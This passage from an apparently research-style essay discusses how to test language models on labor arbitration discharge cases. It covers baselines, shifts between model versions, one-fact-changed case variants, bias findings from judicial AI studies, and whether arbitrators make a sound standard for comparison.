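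The coding also included some of the weighing that the regression was supposed to do. In one case, a drugstore fired a pharmacist for his temper without documenting the customers' complaints. Lambert scored fairness at only −1, partly because the evidence as a whole seemed to be against the pharmacist. A coder preparing a baseline should record facts such as the lack of documentation and leave the weighing to the regression.

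People who argue these cases for a living are a more demanding comparison. Lambert describes a study by Donald Petersen, who asked seven labor lawyers and five union representatives to predict 400 awards. The union won 146 of the 192 cases they expected it to win and lost 111 of the 130 they expected it to lose, so they were right about 80 percent of the time when they predicted a winner. They called another 74 cases even, which was also fairly accurate, since the union won 30 of those and lost 38.

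A language model probably shouldn't have to reach 80 percent on discharge awards. Petersen's forecasters sometimes knew how the arbitrator had ruled on similar issues, and they could set aside the hardest cases. Only about 6 percent of the awards in Petersen's study were split decisions, compared with 28 percent of the Minnesota discharges, and a forecast of a win or a loss can't be right when the decision is split. The best comparison would be to have union and employer advocates read the same test cases as the model and answer the same questions.

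Law students are cheaper, but beating them is weaker evidence of good judgment, since simple classifiers also beat them in the British study by Watson and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also asked their two law-trained readers to mark predictions they had little confidence in, often because the case gave too few facts. A test on awards should do the same. If the students and the model both fail on the marked cases, the problem may be the case text.

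Xie and colleagues found that smaller models trained on thousands of tribunal cases did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 given at most five examples. Those two GPT models are old, so the ranking may well have changed, but a small trained classifier is still worth including. If it matches a current language model, the task may depend more on patterns in the texts than on judgment.

### When a new version decides differently

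A score applies only to the version of the model tested. Ast, George and Dean (2026), in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, measured how much an update can change a model's score. They used 99 customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as failed transfers and unauthorized withdrawals. Randomly selected online jurors had already decided the disputes through Kleros, a dispute resolution service. The models received the jurors' decision rules and decided for either the customer or the company.

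ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' total. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same ruling as 4.7 in 88 of the 99 disputes (88.9 percent). Ten of the 11 changes favored the company, so rulings for the customer fell from 14 to five.

The agreement rate is high mostly because both versions usually ruled for the company. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement between them, so kappa is only about 0.37. At least one version sided with the customer in 15 disputes, and both did in four of those.

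Random variation between runs could explain some of the changes, and the article doesn't report how often a single version changes its decision from one run to the next. But random variation is unlikely to explain why most of the changes went in the same direction. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

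The models' stated reasons also suggest a real shift. Opus 4.8 required more proof from the customer and read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favor. In one dispute, somebody had charged about $60 to a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorized the payment. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defense was weak but held that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

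The same change could have the opposite effect in a discipline case, where the employer has to prove just cause. A model that became stricter about proof might overturn more discharges, while one that read unclear clauses in the company's favor might uphold more. The consumer disputes don't show which effect would be larger, so a researcher has to rerun the discipline test on each new version and report its harsh and lenient errors.

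Kleros has an interest in these results. Federico Ast is its founder and chief executive, William George is its director of research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. A company that sells decisions by groups of jurors benefits from evidence that a single model is unreliable. But the authors have released their data, so others can check the counts. The jurors' decisions aren't an expert standard, so the experiment doesn't establish which version of Claude decided more accurately. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may have different leanings.

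The paper proposes using panels of several models to average out individual leanings. That would help if some models were too harsh and others too lenient. If most leaned toward the company, as ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 did compared with Opus 4.7, a panel's decisions would vary less but mostly keep the same lean.

### No published test on labor awards

No published study appears to have tested a language model on labor arbitration awards. The British tribunal studies are the closest in method, but those tribunals apply a different legal standard. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) tests models on Chinese labor law, partly by having GPT-4 grade the answers. A specialized model did better than general-purpose ones on every type of task, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether models agree with North American arbitrators about discipline.

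The closest thing to a direct comparison was a public event in Toronto. *Settle it in Bytes* (Ted Rogers School of Management, 2024) announced that two prominent labor arbitrators, Paula Knopf and Allen Ponak, would decide three scenarios alongside ChatGPT. The organizers don't seem to have published the decisions. Three scenarios would be too few to estimate an agreement rate anyway, since a model that agreed with arbitrators only half the time would still match all three one time in eight.

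## Changing one fact at a time to test proportionality, mitigation and due process

Two models can both reinstate the machine operator who cleared a jam without his safety lock, even if only one of them gave any weight to his 14 years of service. The other may reinstate almost everyone. A model's rate of agreement with arbitration awards doesn't show this difference, because it measures what the model decided and not which facts the decision depended on.

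A model can match more decisions by relying on facts that shouldn't matter. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age, and asked 16 models for a sentence. On average, the change altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases. With randomness at its minimum, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias, and models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to show more bias.

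Hu and colleagues suggest that models pick up the courts' biases as they learn to predict the courts' decisions. Part of the pattern may be statistical, since erratic answers make any bias harder to detect, and the number of significant biases fell when the researchers made the answers more random. None of the models was very accurate, and the sentences they predicted were off by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and didn't use step-by-step reasoning, and all are now outdated.

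A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what influenced its decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a war crimes appeal and told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. Precedent then no longer had a measurable effect on its decisions, but 89 percent of its explanations still referred to precedent.

A researcher can test the effect of a fact by writing two versions of a case that differ only in that fact, running the model several times on each, and comparing the decisions. If only the employee's disciplinary record differs, a consistent difference in the penalty must come from the record.

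The altered case can be scored without an award, because the test requires only an expected direction of change. Arbitrators can agree on that direction even when they disagree about the outcome. A strict arbitrator might uphold the operator's discharge and a lenient one might suspend him for three days, but both would probably treat him more severely if he had already served a suspension for the same misconduct. Memorization by the model is also less of a problem, since no arbitrator has decided the altered case.

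### Variants of the machine-operator case

The table lists six changes to the invented case, with the effect that each should have on the penalty.

| What changes | Original | Variant | Expected penalty | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | No injuries | The machine started and crushed a co-worker's hand | Heavier | Fairly sure |
| Prior record | One warning for lateness, six years ago | A warning and a five-day suspension for the same offense, both within two years | Heavier | Very sure |
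| Length of service | 14 years | 14 months | Heavier or the same | Unsure |
| Interview | None | The manager heard his explanation before deciding | Heavier or the same | Sure of the direction, not the size |
| Unequal treatment | A co-worker got a three-day suspension for the same act | The company discharged the co-worker too | Heavier | Very sure |
| Irrelevant detail | The machine packs cereal | The machine packs soap | The same | Very sure |

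Arbitrators are most likely to agree about the prior record, because under progressive discipline a repeated offense brings a heavier penalty. They are nearly as likely to agree about the co-worker's discharge, since it removes the union's best comparison. They might agree less about the crushed hand. Serious harm normally supports a heavier penalty, but the operator was equally careless in both versions, and some arbitrators may think the penalty should depend on his conduct rather than on luck.

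Adding the missing interview to the facts can only strengthen the company's case. The effect should be small for arbitrators who think the lack of an interview did no harm, since the employee admits the act, and large for those who would have canceled the discipline because there was no interview. If a model's judgment doesn't change, that is therefore consistent with the first group's view and shouldn't be counted as a mistake.

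Changing one fact often makes another sentence false. An employee with 14 months' service can't have received a warning six years ago, and the union can no longer argue that the company ignored 14 years of good service. He would also have less service than the co-worker who got three days, which weakens the claim of unequal treatment. Changing the employee's disciplinary record causes a similar problem, because a co-worker with no earlier discipline is a poor comparison for somebody with a recent suspension. For those two pairs, the researcher should remove the lateness warning and the co-worker from both versions and adjust the arguments to match.

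Every relevant change in the table either makes the penalty heavier or has no effect. That is a problem if the model already upholds the discharge in the original case, because no heavier penalty is available. The researcher should also start from a version in which the operator has two recent suspensions for the same offense, and make changes that favor him. For example, a supervisor might have told him that morning to clear jams quickly and not bother with the lock.

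Finding a truly irrelevant detail takes care. Hu and colleagues left out certain crimes when they varied some facts because, for example, a defendant's occupation can properly matter in a bribery case. In a discipline case about a missing lock, a sick parent at home might seem irrelevant, but some arbitrators would treat it as a reason for the worker's distraction. The product in the machine is a safer choice. It would also be worth including a detail with some emotional pull, such as that the worker coaches a children's football team, after checking that arbitrators agree it shouldn't count.

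### Does long service really help?

Length of service is the hardest row of the table to fill in because the evidence from awards seems to conflict. Cooper and colleagues counted the reasons arbitrators gave in 454 Minnesota awards that reduced a penalty because of mitigating factors. Many awards included more than one reason.

| Reason for reducing the penalty | Share of the 454 awards |
|---|---|
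| Penalty too severe for the offense | 34% |
| Good work record | 33% |
| No progressive discipline | 27% |
| Length of service | 23% |
| No serious harm | 14% |
| Good faith | 13% |
| Rehabilitation, such as treatment for addiction | 11% |
| Provocation | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The most common reason, "too severe," can't be made into a variant because it is the arbitrator's conclusion. A test would need to change the facts that led to it.

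Almost a quarter of these awards mentioned long service. But years of service did not significantly predict the outcome when Bognanno and colleagues analyzed the discharge awards from the same archive. They compared each length-of-service group with grievants who had worked for the employer for 20 years or more, controlling for the type of offense, the arbitrator and other differences.

| Years of service | Difference in the chance that the discharge stands, compared with 20 years or more | Margin of error |
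|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 7 points higher | ±14 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 points higher | ±10 |
| 5 to 10 | 2 points lower | ±10 |
| 10 to 20 | 9 points higher | ±10 |

The longest-serving employees do better in three of the four estimates, but there is no steady trend, and chance could explain each difference. The margins of error are wide enough to fit either a 10-point advantage for a long-serving employee over a new one or no advantage. An earlier study by Nelson and Uddin, which Bognanno and colleagues cite, did find that the chance of reinstatement rose with seniority, but it controlled for fewer factors.

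The two Minnesota findings can both be right, because the count of reasons covers only awards in which the employee got a lighter penalty. Nobody counted how many employees with equally long service lost their cases, and an arbitrator who upholds a discharge has less reason to discuss the grievant's 20 years of good service.

The missing data on work records could also hide a real effect. Long-service employees have had more time to collect warnings and suspensions. Suppose long service lowers the chance that a discharge stands by 10 percentage points, from 40 to 30 percent for employees with clean records and from 80 to 70 percent for those with earlier suspensions. If a quarter of the short-service grievants and half of the long-service ones have earlier suspensions, arbitrators will uphold 50 percent of the discharges in both groups. A researcher who doesn't know the records would conclude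 that length of service makes no difference.

Employers' choices could have the same result. If a company expects an arbitrator to be lenient with a 25-year employee, it may fire that employee only for very serious or very well-proved misconduct. Bognanno and colleagues raise this possibility and regard their large sample as some protection against it. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it still omits the weak cases against long-serving employees that employers never pursued.

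Long service may also count mainly when the employee has a good record. Bognanno and colleagues quote a standard treatise, *How Arbitration Works*, which says that long service favors the employee "particularly if unblemished." Four versions of one case can test this by combining long or short service with a clean or poor record. A model's decisions fit the doctrine well if it gives the operator a lighter penalty for 14 clean years but not for 14 years with three suspensions.

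Two versions of a case can differ in the employee's length of service while keeping the employee's record the same, which wasn't possible with the archived awards. But because the awards leave the effect of service so uncertain, a researcher shouldn't mark a model down for ignoring it. Only a consistently heavier penalty for longer service would look wrong, and even then an arbitrator might argue that a long-serving employee should have known the safety rule best.

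### A second punishment for a proven offense

A test of due process works best when guilt isn't in doubt, since the model then can't reach the right result by doubting the charge. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) summarizes a suitable award. ATI Ladish Forging discovered that an apprentice millwright had submitted false records of his apprenticeship hours. It canceled the apprenticeship and demoted him to maintenance laborer. Later it suspended and then discharged him for the same records, about six weeks after the original discipline, though it had discovered nothing new.

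The arbitrator, Cary Morgen, found that the man had knowingly submitted false records, but ruled that the company lacked just cause to discharge him. The demotion was already a substantial penalty, and punishing him again for the same act was double jeopardy, which violated due process.

Daugherty's seven questions don't cover whether the employer has already punished the employee for the same misconduct. A model that uses them as a checklist could therefore find notice, an investigation, solid proof and a serious offense, and uphold the discharge.

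Three versions of these facts would show whether a model recognizes the problem.

| Version | Guilt | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| The company demotes him, then discharges him for the same records | Proved | Should not stand |
| The company discharges him at once, with no demotion | Proved | Much more likely to stand |
| After the demotion, he submits more false records, and the company discharges him for those | Proved | Much more likely to stand |

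The model's answer about guilt should be the same in every version. If it finds the falsification proved in the second version but doubtful in the first, the unfair procedure has changed its judgment of the facts. The third version tests whether the model rejects only a second punishment for the same act or any discharge that follows a demotion.

A model might also reinstate him in the first version because he had "suffered enough," which is a judgment about proportionality rather than due process. To separate the two, the researcher can reduce the original penalty from a demotion to a one-day suspension. The employee has then hardly suffered, but the company has still punished him for the act, so the objection to a second punishment remains. The second punishment should again come about six weeks later, because some arbitrators might object less strongly to a company that corrected a very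 light penalty the next day.

The same change can be made to the machine-operator case. The plant manager suspends him for three days, and after he serves the suspension and returns to work, head office orders his discharge. This probably tests due process more clearly than the missing interview, because arbitrators disagree about the effect of a missing interview.

### What two judicial experiments found

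Posner and Saran have run the most relevant experiments on whether a model follows legally relevant facts and ignores the rest. *Judge AI* repeated an earlier study in which 31 US federal judges decided the appeal of an army officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The study used four versions of the case, varying the defendant and the precedent. The defendant either regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the court. The precedent supported either affirming or reversing the conviction.

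GPT-4o decided each version 25 times, for 100 runs in all. The differences that Posner and Saran report imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

| | GPT-4o | Law students | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favors affirming, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Precedent favors affirming, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Precedent favors reversing, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 60% | 83% |
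| Precedent favors reversing, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The opposite was true of the judges, though there were only 31 of them, so each percentage is based on a few people. These results don't establish whether the judges were wrong to decide as they did.

The table also shows that GPT-4o responded to precedent but often didn't follow it. When precedent favored reversal, it still affirmed about three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward affirming in general, like appeals courts, which usually affirm. A model could similarly lean toward upholding discharges. Comparing two versions of a case that differ in one fact separates this lean, which affects both versions, from the model's response to the changed fact.

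Newer models varied more. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro responded to precedent but not to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both. Gemini 2.5 Pro affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often at one randomness setting and showed no effect of sympathy at the other. GPT-4.1 went against precedent at one setting and followed it at the other. All these models, like GPT-4o, are outdated.

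Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents, while some later models could read everything. But by their own description, the details about the defendant's character were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Differences between the models seem a likelier explanation.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up using a more ordinary case, repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. Kansas capped the injured woman's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Versions of the case varied the legal test for choosing between the two states, the place of the accident, and whether the woman or the driver was more sympathetic. GPT-5 gave the legally expected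 answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but some older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges may have been responding to something the experiment didn't vary. They chose the law without a cap 69 percent of the time, although it was the expected answer in only 54 percent of their cases. Posner and Saran think some judges may have considered it unjust to limit a badly injured person's damages.

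GPT-5's perfect score is still striking, although the model has since been superseded. But the score is limited evidence about discipline, because each version had a single expected answer. Half of the versions used a fixed legal rule, and the other half used a looser standard that the experiment's designers had set up to favor one state. The just cause standard seldom favors one penalty so clearly. A perfect score also can't show whether sympathy had an influence too weak to change the answers, and sympathy might sway the same model in a closer case.

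In *Judge AI*, the effect of precedent disappeared when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 judges would affirm. The model answered 18 in three of the four versions and 17 in the other. Asking how many of 100 arbitrators would uphold a discharge is a good way to get probabilities from a model, but it could hide the model's response to a changed fact. The researcher should also run at least some of the variants with a direct question.

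### Small offenses and large ones

A pair of cases can show that a model punishes a serious offense more than a trivial one, but not how it treats the offenses in between. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference between models and people in that middle range. In its experiment, one player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could then give up as many as nine of them to wipe out the first player's share.

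People punished more often as the split became more unequal. The models rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16 to 14 and then stayed nearly flat up to 20 to 10. Their punishments were also equally severe for every split, because the observer could only take everything or nothing. The models gave less weight than people did to what they would lose by punishing.

The models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all long outdated, and a points game is very different from a discharge hearing. But the same fault would matter a great deal in discipline, where most of the difficulty is in telling moderate offenses from serious ones. Comparing only an equal split with a 20-to-10 split would not have revealed the fault.

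The seriousness test should therefore have several steps. For the machine operator, they could be:

1. He switches the power off but forgets the lock.
2. He leaves the power on and reaches in.
3. He does the same an hour after a supervisor has reminded him about the lock.
4. He removes a co-worker's lock and starts the machine while the co-worker is reaching into it.

An arbitrator might think a warning was enough in the first version and discharge was right in the last. The model's answer should include the just penalty as well as whether the discharge stands, since an arbitrator could reasonably overturn the discharge in the first three versions and still see a large difference between them.

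Liu and colleagues also found that asking people or models to report emotions before deciding led them to punish more. Extra questions about how the model views the grievant should therefore come after the decision or in a separate run.

### Victims, status and remorse

Some facts strongly influence judgments although they have little to do with the penalty. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) changed single details in short stories and compared the models' responses with published results for people. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), none of which are current.

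In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in the altered version the classmate breaks it. The damage is not evidence about the student's character, but people rated her half a point more moral on a nine-point scale when she was a victim, and the models' ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. A similar effect in a discipline case could lead a model to give too much weight to an injured co-worker's account of a fight.

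Another story varied the job of someone who stole from patients. People gave a doctor about eight months more in prison than a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more, ChatGPT's and Gemini's sentences for the two jobs differed by only a few months in either direction, and Claude gave no usable answers. Liu treats the longer sentence as a bias, which is debatable because patients have to trust a doctor more than a receptionist, and the Douglas factors for US federal employees explicitly include job level. The averages are based on only ten runs, and individual answers varied widely, so the smaller differences could be chance.

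A grievant's apology is more clearly relevant, because it may show that lesser discipline would work. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect of similar statements in criminal cases. Twenty models made 432,000 decisions as jurors in 500 invented cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, gave a justification or appealed for sympathy.

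| Model | Lighter verdict with the statement | Heavier verdict with the statement | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.8% | 14.3% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |

The statement made verdicts more severe on average for 15 of the 20 models. Stronger remorse went with lighter verdicts for some models, including DeepSeek V4, and with heavier ones for others, including Grok, but it made no clear difference for half of the models. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission. These models are newer than those in the other experiments, but later versions have replaced the leading ones, and GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 were already old when tested.

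It isn't clear how many of these changes the statements caused. A model may give a different verdict when it reads the same text again, and Wu doesn't report how often that happened. GPT-5.5's verdicts became lighter and heavier almost equally often, which is what random variation would produce. Each statement was also about 15 sentences long and could contain admissions, excuses and inconsistencies along with the remorse, so it changed many facts at once.

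In a discipline case, the researcher can isolate remorse better by having the machine operator admit the act in both versions. In one he says he was wrong and will use the lock from now on, and in the other he says the rule is a waste of time. Since guilt is settled, the apology can't count as a confession. Most arbitrators would probably be more lenient when he apologizes, because calling the rule a waste of time strongly suggests he will break it again.

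### Measuring the response

Every variant needs a comparison with how often the model changes its decision when the text stays the same. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs at a later date with the same settings, 24 of the decisions differed. A single run of each version could therefore show a change even if the altered fact had no effect. The simplest control is to run the original text twice as many times as each variant and compare one half of those runs with the other. If the decision differs in 20 percent of those comparisons, and in 21 percent of comparisons between the original and a version where the machine packs soap instead of cereal, the product probably doesn't affect the decision.

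Even 25 runs of each version give only a rough answer. If the model upholds the discharge in 40 percent of runs of the original and 70 percent of runs of the variant, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 26 points. More runs would shrink the margin but would still test only this one operator's case, so it is better to make the same kind of change in many different cases. Thirty base cases and six variants of each make 210 texts, and running each text 25 times produces 5,250 decisions.

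Results should be reported separately for each kind of change. Suppose a worse prior record leads to a heavier penalty in 26 of the 30 cases, no change in three and a lighter penalty in one, while adding an interview changes the outcome in only two. A combined score would hide that the model responds to the record but barely to that part of due process. A researcher who tests 20 irrelevant details at the 5 percent significance level should also expect one false alarm by chance.

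Arbitrators can easily check the direction of a change by reading both versions of a case and saying whether the penalty should be heavier, lighter or the same. The size of the change is harder to check, because someone who sees both versions knows which fact is being tested and may exaggerate its importance. Different arbitrators should therefore read each version, as in Malin and Biernat's survey. If 30 percent of one group would uphold the operator's discharge with a clean record, and 75 percent of another group would uphold it with a recent suspension, a model that upholds it 30 percent of the time in the first version and 35 percent in the second has moved in the right direction but far too little.

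## What a high or low score would show

Suppose a model matches 64 percent of new discharge awards, and a panel of arbitrators reading the same files matches 66 percent. If other explanations for the score can be ruled out, this result supports the claim that the model predicts awards about as well as arbitrators do. It would not be enough to show an employer that the model could decide grievances.

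### From predicting awards to deciding cases

People could draw at least five claims from a good score. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model predicts awards | Better results than simple baselines on new awards, with the arbitrator's conclusions removed from the facts |
| It knows arbitral norms | Correct statements of the norms, and correct use of them in unfamiliar cases |
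| It weighs facts as arbitrators do | Paired variants in which its decisions change in the same direction as theirs, and by a similar amount |
| Its judgments are fair | Good reasons to trust arbitrators' judgments, and checks that it ignores facts such as the grievant's sex |
| It could decide cases | A trial in real disputes, with both sides' consent, that measures its mistakes and whether the parties accept its decisions |

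A model could predict awards fairly well without knowing any norms, by learning which offenses usually end in an upheld discharge. Knowing the norms also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but under 40 percent for legal reasoning, and some of their written judgments cited provisions that don't exist. Newer models would probably do much better, but a researcher still has to test knowledge and judgment separately.

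The last claim in the table needs a different kind of study. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. It separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with its advice. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. In the first randomized trial of such a tool in court, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from the control group's. This may be because the tool's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions. Anyone who wants to give arbitrators a model's advice would need a similar trial, even if the model scores well on its own.

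In a test built on awards, the arbitrator's decision is the only measure of correctness, so a model that judged better than arbitrators would lose points where it disagreed with them. In research on bail, a researcher can check whether the judge or the tool was right about a released defendant by seeing whether the defendant came to court. A researcher could similarly follow reinstated employees to see whether they got into trouble again. But nobody can observe how the employees who stayed fired would have behaved, and good conduct after reinstatement wouldn't prove that the discharge had been unjust.

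### Rival explanations

A high score would not prove even that a model can predict awards, and a low score could have causes other than poor judgment.

| Score | Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Outcome leakage | Agreement falls sharply when someone rewrites the same cases in neutral words |
| High | Memory of the awards | The model does better on awards from before its training cutoff than on later ones with the same outcomes, and repeats the original result after a decisive fact changes |
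| High | Base rates | The model upholds nearly every discharge whatever the facts, and its kappa is close to 0 |
| Low | Missing evidence | Arbitrators who read the same file also miss the award, and both they and the model improve when they get the hearing transcript |
| Low | Unclear standard | Agreement rises when the prompt specifies how much to defer to the employer and how much proof to require |
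| Low | Arbitrator disagreement | The model's mismatches are mostly in cases that divide a panel |
| Low | Poor judgment | The model departs from the award in cases where the whole panel agrees with it |

A panel is the most useful check on a low score. Suppose a model matches only 55 percent of 60 awards, and all seven panel members gave the same answer in 25 of the 60 cases. If the model gave the panel's answer in 24 of those 25, its low score is mostly due to hard cases or thin files. If it did so in only 15, it has a real problem judging discipline.

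Several explanations can apply at once, and their effects can partly cancel out. Leaked conclusions might raise a score by ten points while missing evidence lowers it by ten, leaving an ordinary-looking result that measures very little. The checks on leakage and memory are therefore worth running even when the score is disappointing.

### Do arbitrators compromise to stay in work?

The claim that a model's judgments are fair depends on whether arbitrators are worth imitating, and there is a good case that they are. The busiest have decided dozens of discipline cases in Minnesota alone. Neither side can normally impose an arbitrator on the other, so one known for favoring employers or unions should struggle to find work. Arbitrators also explain their decisions in writing, so the losing side and later critics can examine their reasons.

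Critics argue that the same dependence on both sides may lead an arbitrator who wants more work to give each side something, either by splitting individual awards or by letting each side win about half the time. Colvin and Pike (2013), in *Beyond Baby-Splitting*, point out that this argument depends on three assumptions: that the parties want a favorable arbitrator rather than a fair one, that the arbitrator cares equally about pleasing both, and that pleasing them matters more to the arbitrator than professional ethics or a wider reputation for integrity.

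A study of all 440 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed with an award in 2008 looked for signs of compromise. These disputes arose under individual contracts or procedures set by the employer, not union contracts. Employees who brought claims under the employer's procedures won 25 percent of the time, and those with individually negotiated agreements won 65 percent. Neither figure suggests that arbitrators were splitting wins evenly between employees and employers. Arbitrators also rarely awarded middling sums under the employers' procedures, where only 17 of 196 cases ended with the claimant getting between 20 and 80 percent of the amount claimed. The most common outcome was no award, followed by an award of more than 80 percent of the claim.

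Results differed for claims above $500,000, where the most common outcome was no award and the second most common was less than 20 percent of the claim. Awards that low could be a compromise, but they could also be a sensible response to inflated claims.

This is weaker evidence about labor arbitration. An employee without a union will probably never need an arbitrator again, but the employer may, so an arbitrator who wants future work has more reason to favor the employer than to compromise. In labor arbitration, both the union and the employer use arbitrators repeatedly, so the temptation to satisfy both should be stronger.

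The labor awards alone don't show whether arbitrators compromise or balance wins between the two sides. In the Minnesota sample that Bognanno and colleagues studied, 28 percent of discharges ended in reinstatement with partial or no back pay. Some of those awards may be compromises, but the same result is reasonable for a guilty employee with a good record. The nearly even split between upheld and overturned discharges isn't evidence of balancing either, because it could also result from settlements, which tend to remove the clear cases. *Dismissal Laws in Australia* (Freyens and Gong, 2015) describes an influential theory that, under certain conditions, each side then wins about half of the remaining hearings, whatever the judge's leanings.

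Malin and Biernat's survey of arbitrators is more helpful, because the respondents had no parties to please. Between 29 and 46 percent of them still chose to reduce the penalty in each case, so arbitrators' wish for future work can't be the only reason for split decisions. Habits from real cases might carry over to a survey, though. A panel study could test this further. If the original arbitrators split their decisions much more often than panel members did on the same files, pressure from the parties would become a more likely explanation.

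### Do their earlier careers matter?

Many arbitrators once represented employers or unions. Southey, Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *The potential influence of prior work experience on unfair dismissal arbitration decisions*, studied 565 misconduct dismissal cases that members of Australia's national workplace tribunal decided between July 2000 and June 2010. They grouped the 58 members by the jobs they had held before appointment.

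| Earlier career | Members | Decisions | Worker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management or employers' side | 17 | 207 | 37% |
| Mixed, or other work such as public service | 20 | 159 | 45% |
| Unions or workers' side | 21 | 199 | 53% |

The tribunal assigns members to cases, so the parties' choices can't explain the gap. Freyens and Gong used 2,223 dismissal decisions by 81 members to test whether assignment was effectively random, and they also found that members' work background affected outcomes. Their data cover some of the same years at the same tribunal, so the two studies aren't fully independent. If the three groups heard similar cases, the 16-point gap means that at least 16% of cases would have ended differently before a former union representative than before a former manager.

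Southey and colleagues think members may have different ideas about how to manage conflict at work. They don't call the gap bias, and say that proving a bias toward workers or employers would take a specific psychological test. Their significance test treats the 565 decisions as independent, although a few busy members with unusual records could have widened the gap. Earlier research on arbitrators' backgrounds had mixed results. Southey and colleagues cite a 1983 study that compared a dozen former occupations and found no significant relationship with awards.

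The groups also seemed to weigh facts differently. An apology multiplied a worker's odds of winning by almost seven before former managers and by almost four before former union representatives, but had no significant effect before members with mixed careers. Only the mixed group gave significant weight to earlier offenses. Each group's analysis estimated 27 effects from about 200 decisions or fewer, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

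An arbitrator's earlier career may matter less in American labor arbitration than in Australian tribunals. The Australian government appoints tribunal members until they reach 65, and the parties have to accept whoever gets the case. An American employer can usually refuse a former union lawyer with a record of one-sided awards. American arbitrators depend on the parties to choose them, which might encourage compromise but may also keep out the most partisan arbitrators.

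It still makes sense to use arbitrators as the standard, since no other group has decided so many of these disputes with both sides' consent. But the test should record each arbitrator's earlier career and report results separately by background. If a model matches 70 percent of awards by former employer advocates and 50 percent of awards by former union advocates, after adjusting for the different mix of outcomes, its judgments may reflect the employers' view of a fair penalty.

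### When the model ignores something that sways experts

A model's decisions can also differ from arbitrators' awards because a fact that influences arbitrators doesn't affect the model. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, whether the defendant was sympathetic affected the judges' decisions but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Sympathy was supposed to be legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o might seem to be the better judge.

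Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals, mainly because it decided the case much as law students did, and they find it implausible that the students were better judges too. But law students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at setting aside an irrelevant fact. None of the judges mentioned sympathy when they explained their decisions, and some presumably would have if they had considered it a proper reason. The judges had an hour to decide, and three of the 31 reached a result that contradicted their own written reasoning, so haste may explain part of their difference from the model.

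Posner and Saran's stronger argument is that law is always incomplete. New York law, for example, tells judges to set bail according to the risk that a defendant will flee, but many also consider public safety and the seriousness of the charge. These judges may be disobeying the statute, or they may be sensibly correcting one that is too narrow. The judges who avoided a damages cap in Posner and Saran's later study may have had a similar motive. Posner and Saran conclude that there is no objective standard for deciding whether the model or the judges did better.

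In a discipline case, the line between relevant and irrelevant facts is even less clear, because just cause covers much more than a narrow legal rule. Freyens and Gong note that Australian tribunal members have occasionally ruled for employees because of the hardship of losing the job, rather than any fault in the employer's reasons or procedure. A model that ignored hardship would fail to predict those decisions, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it should consider hardship.

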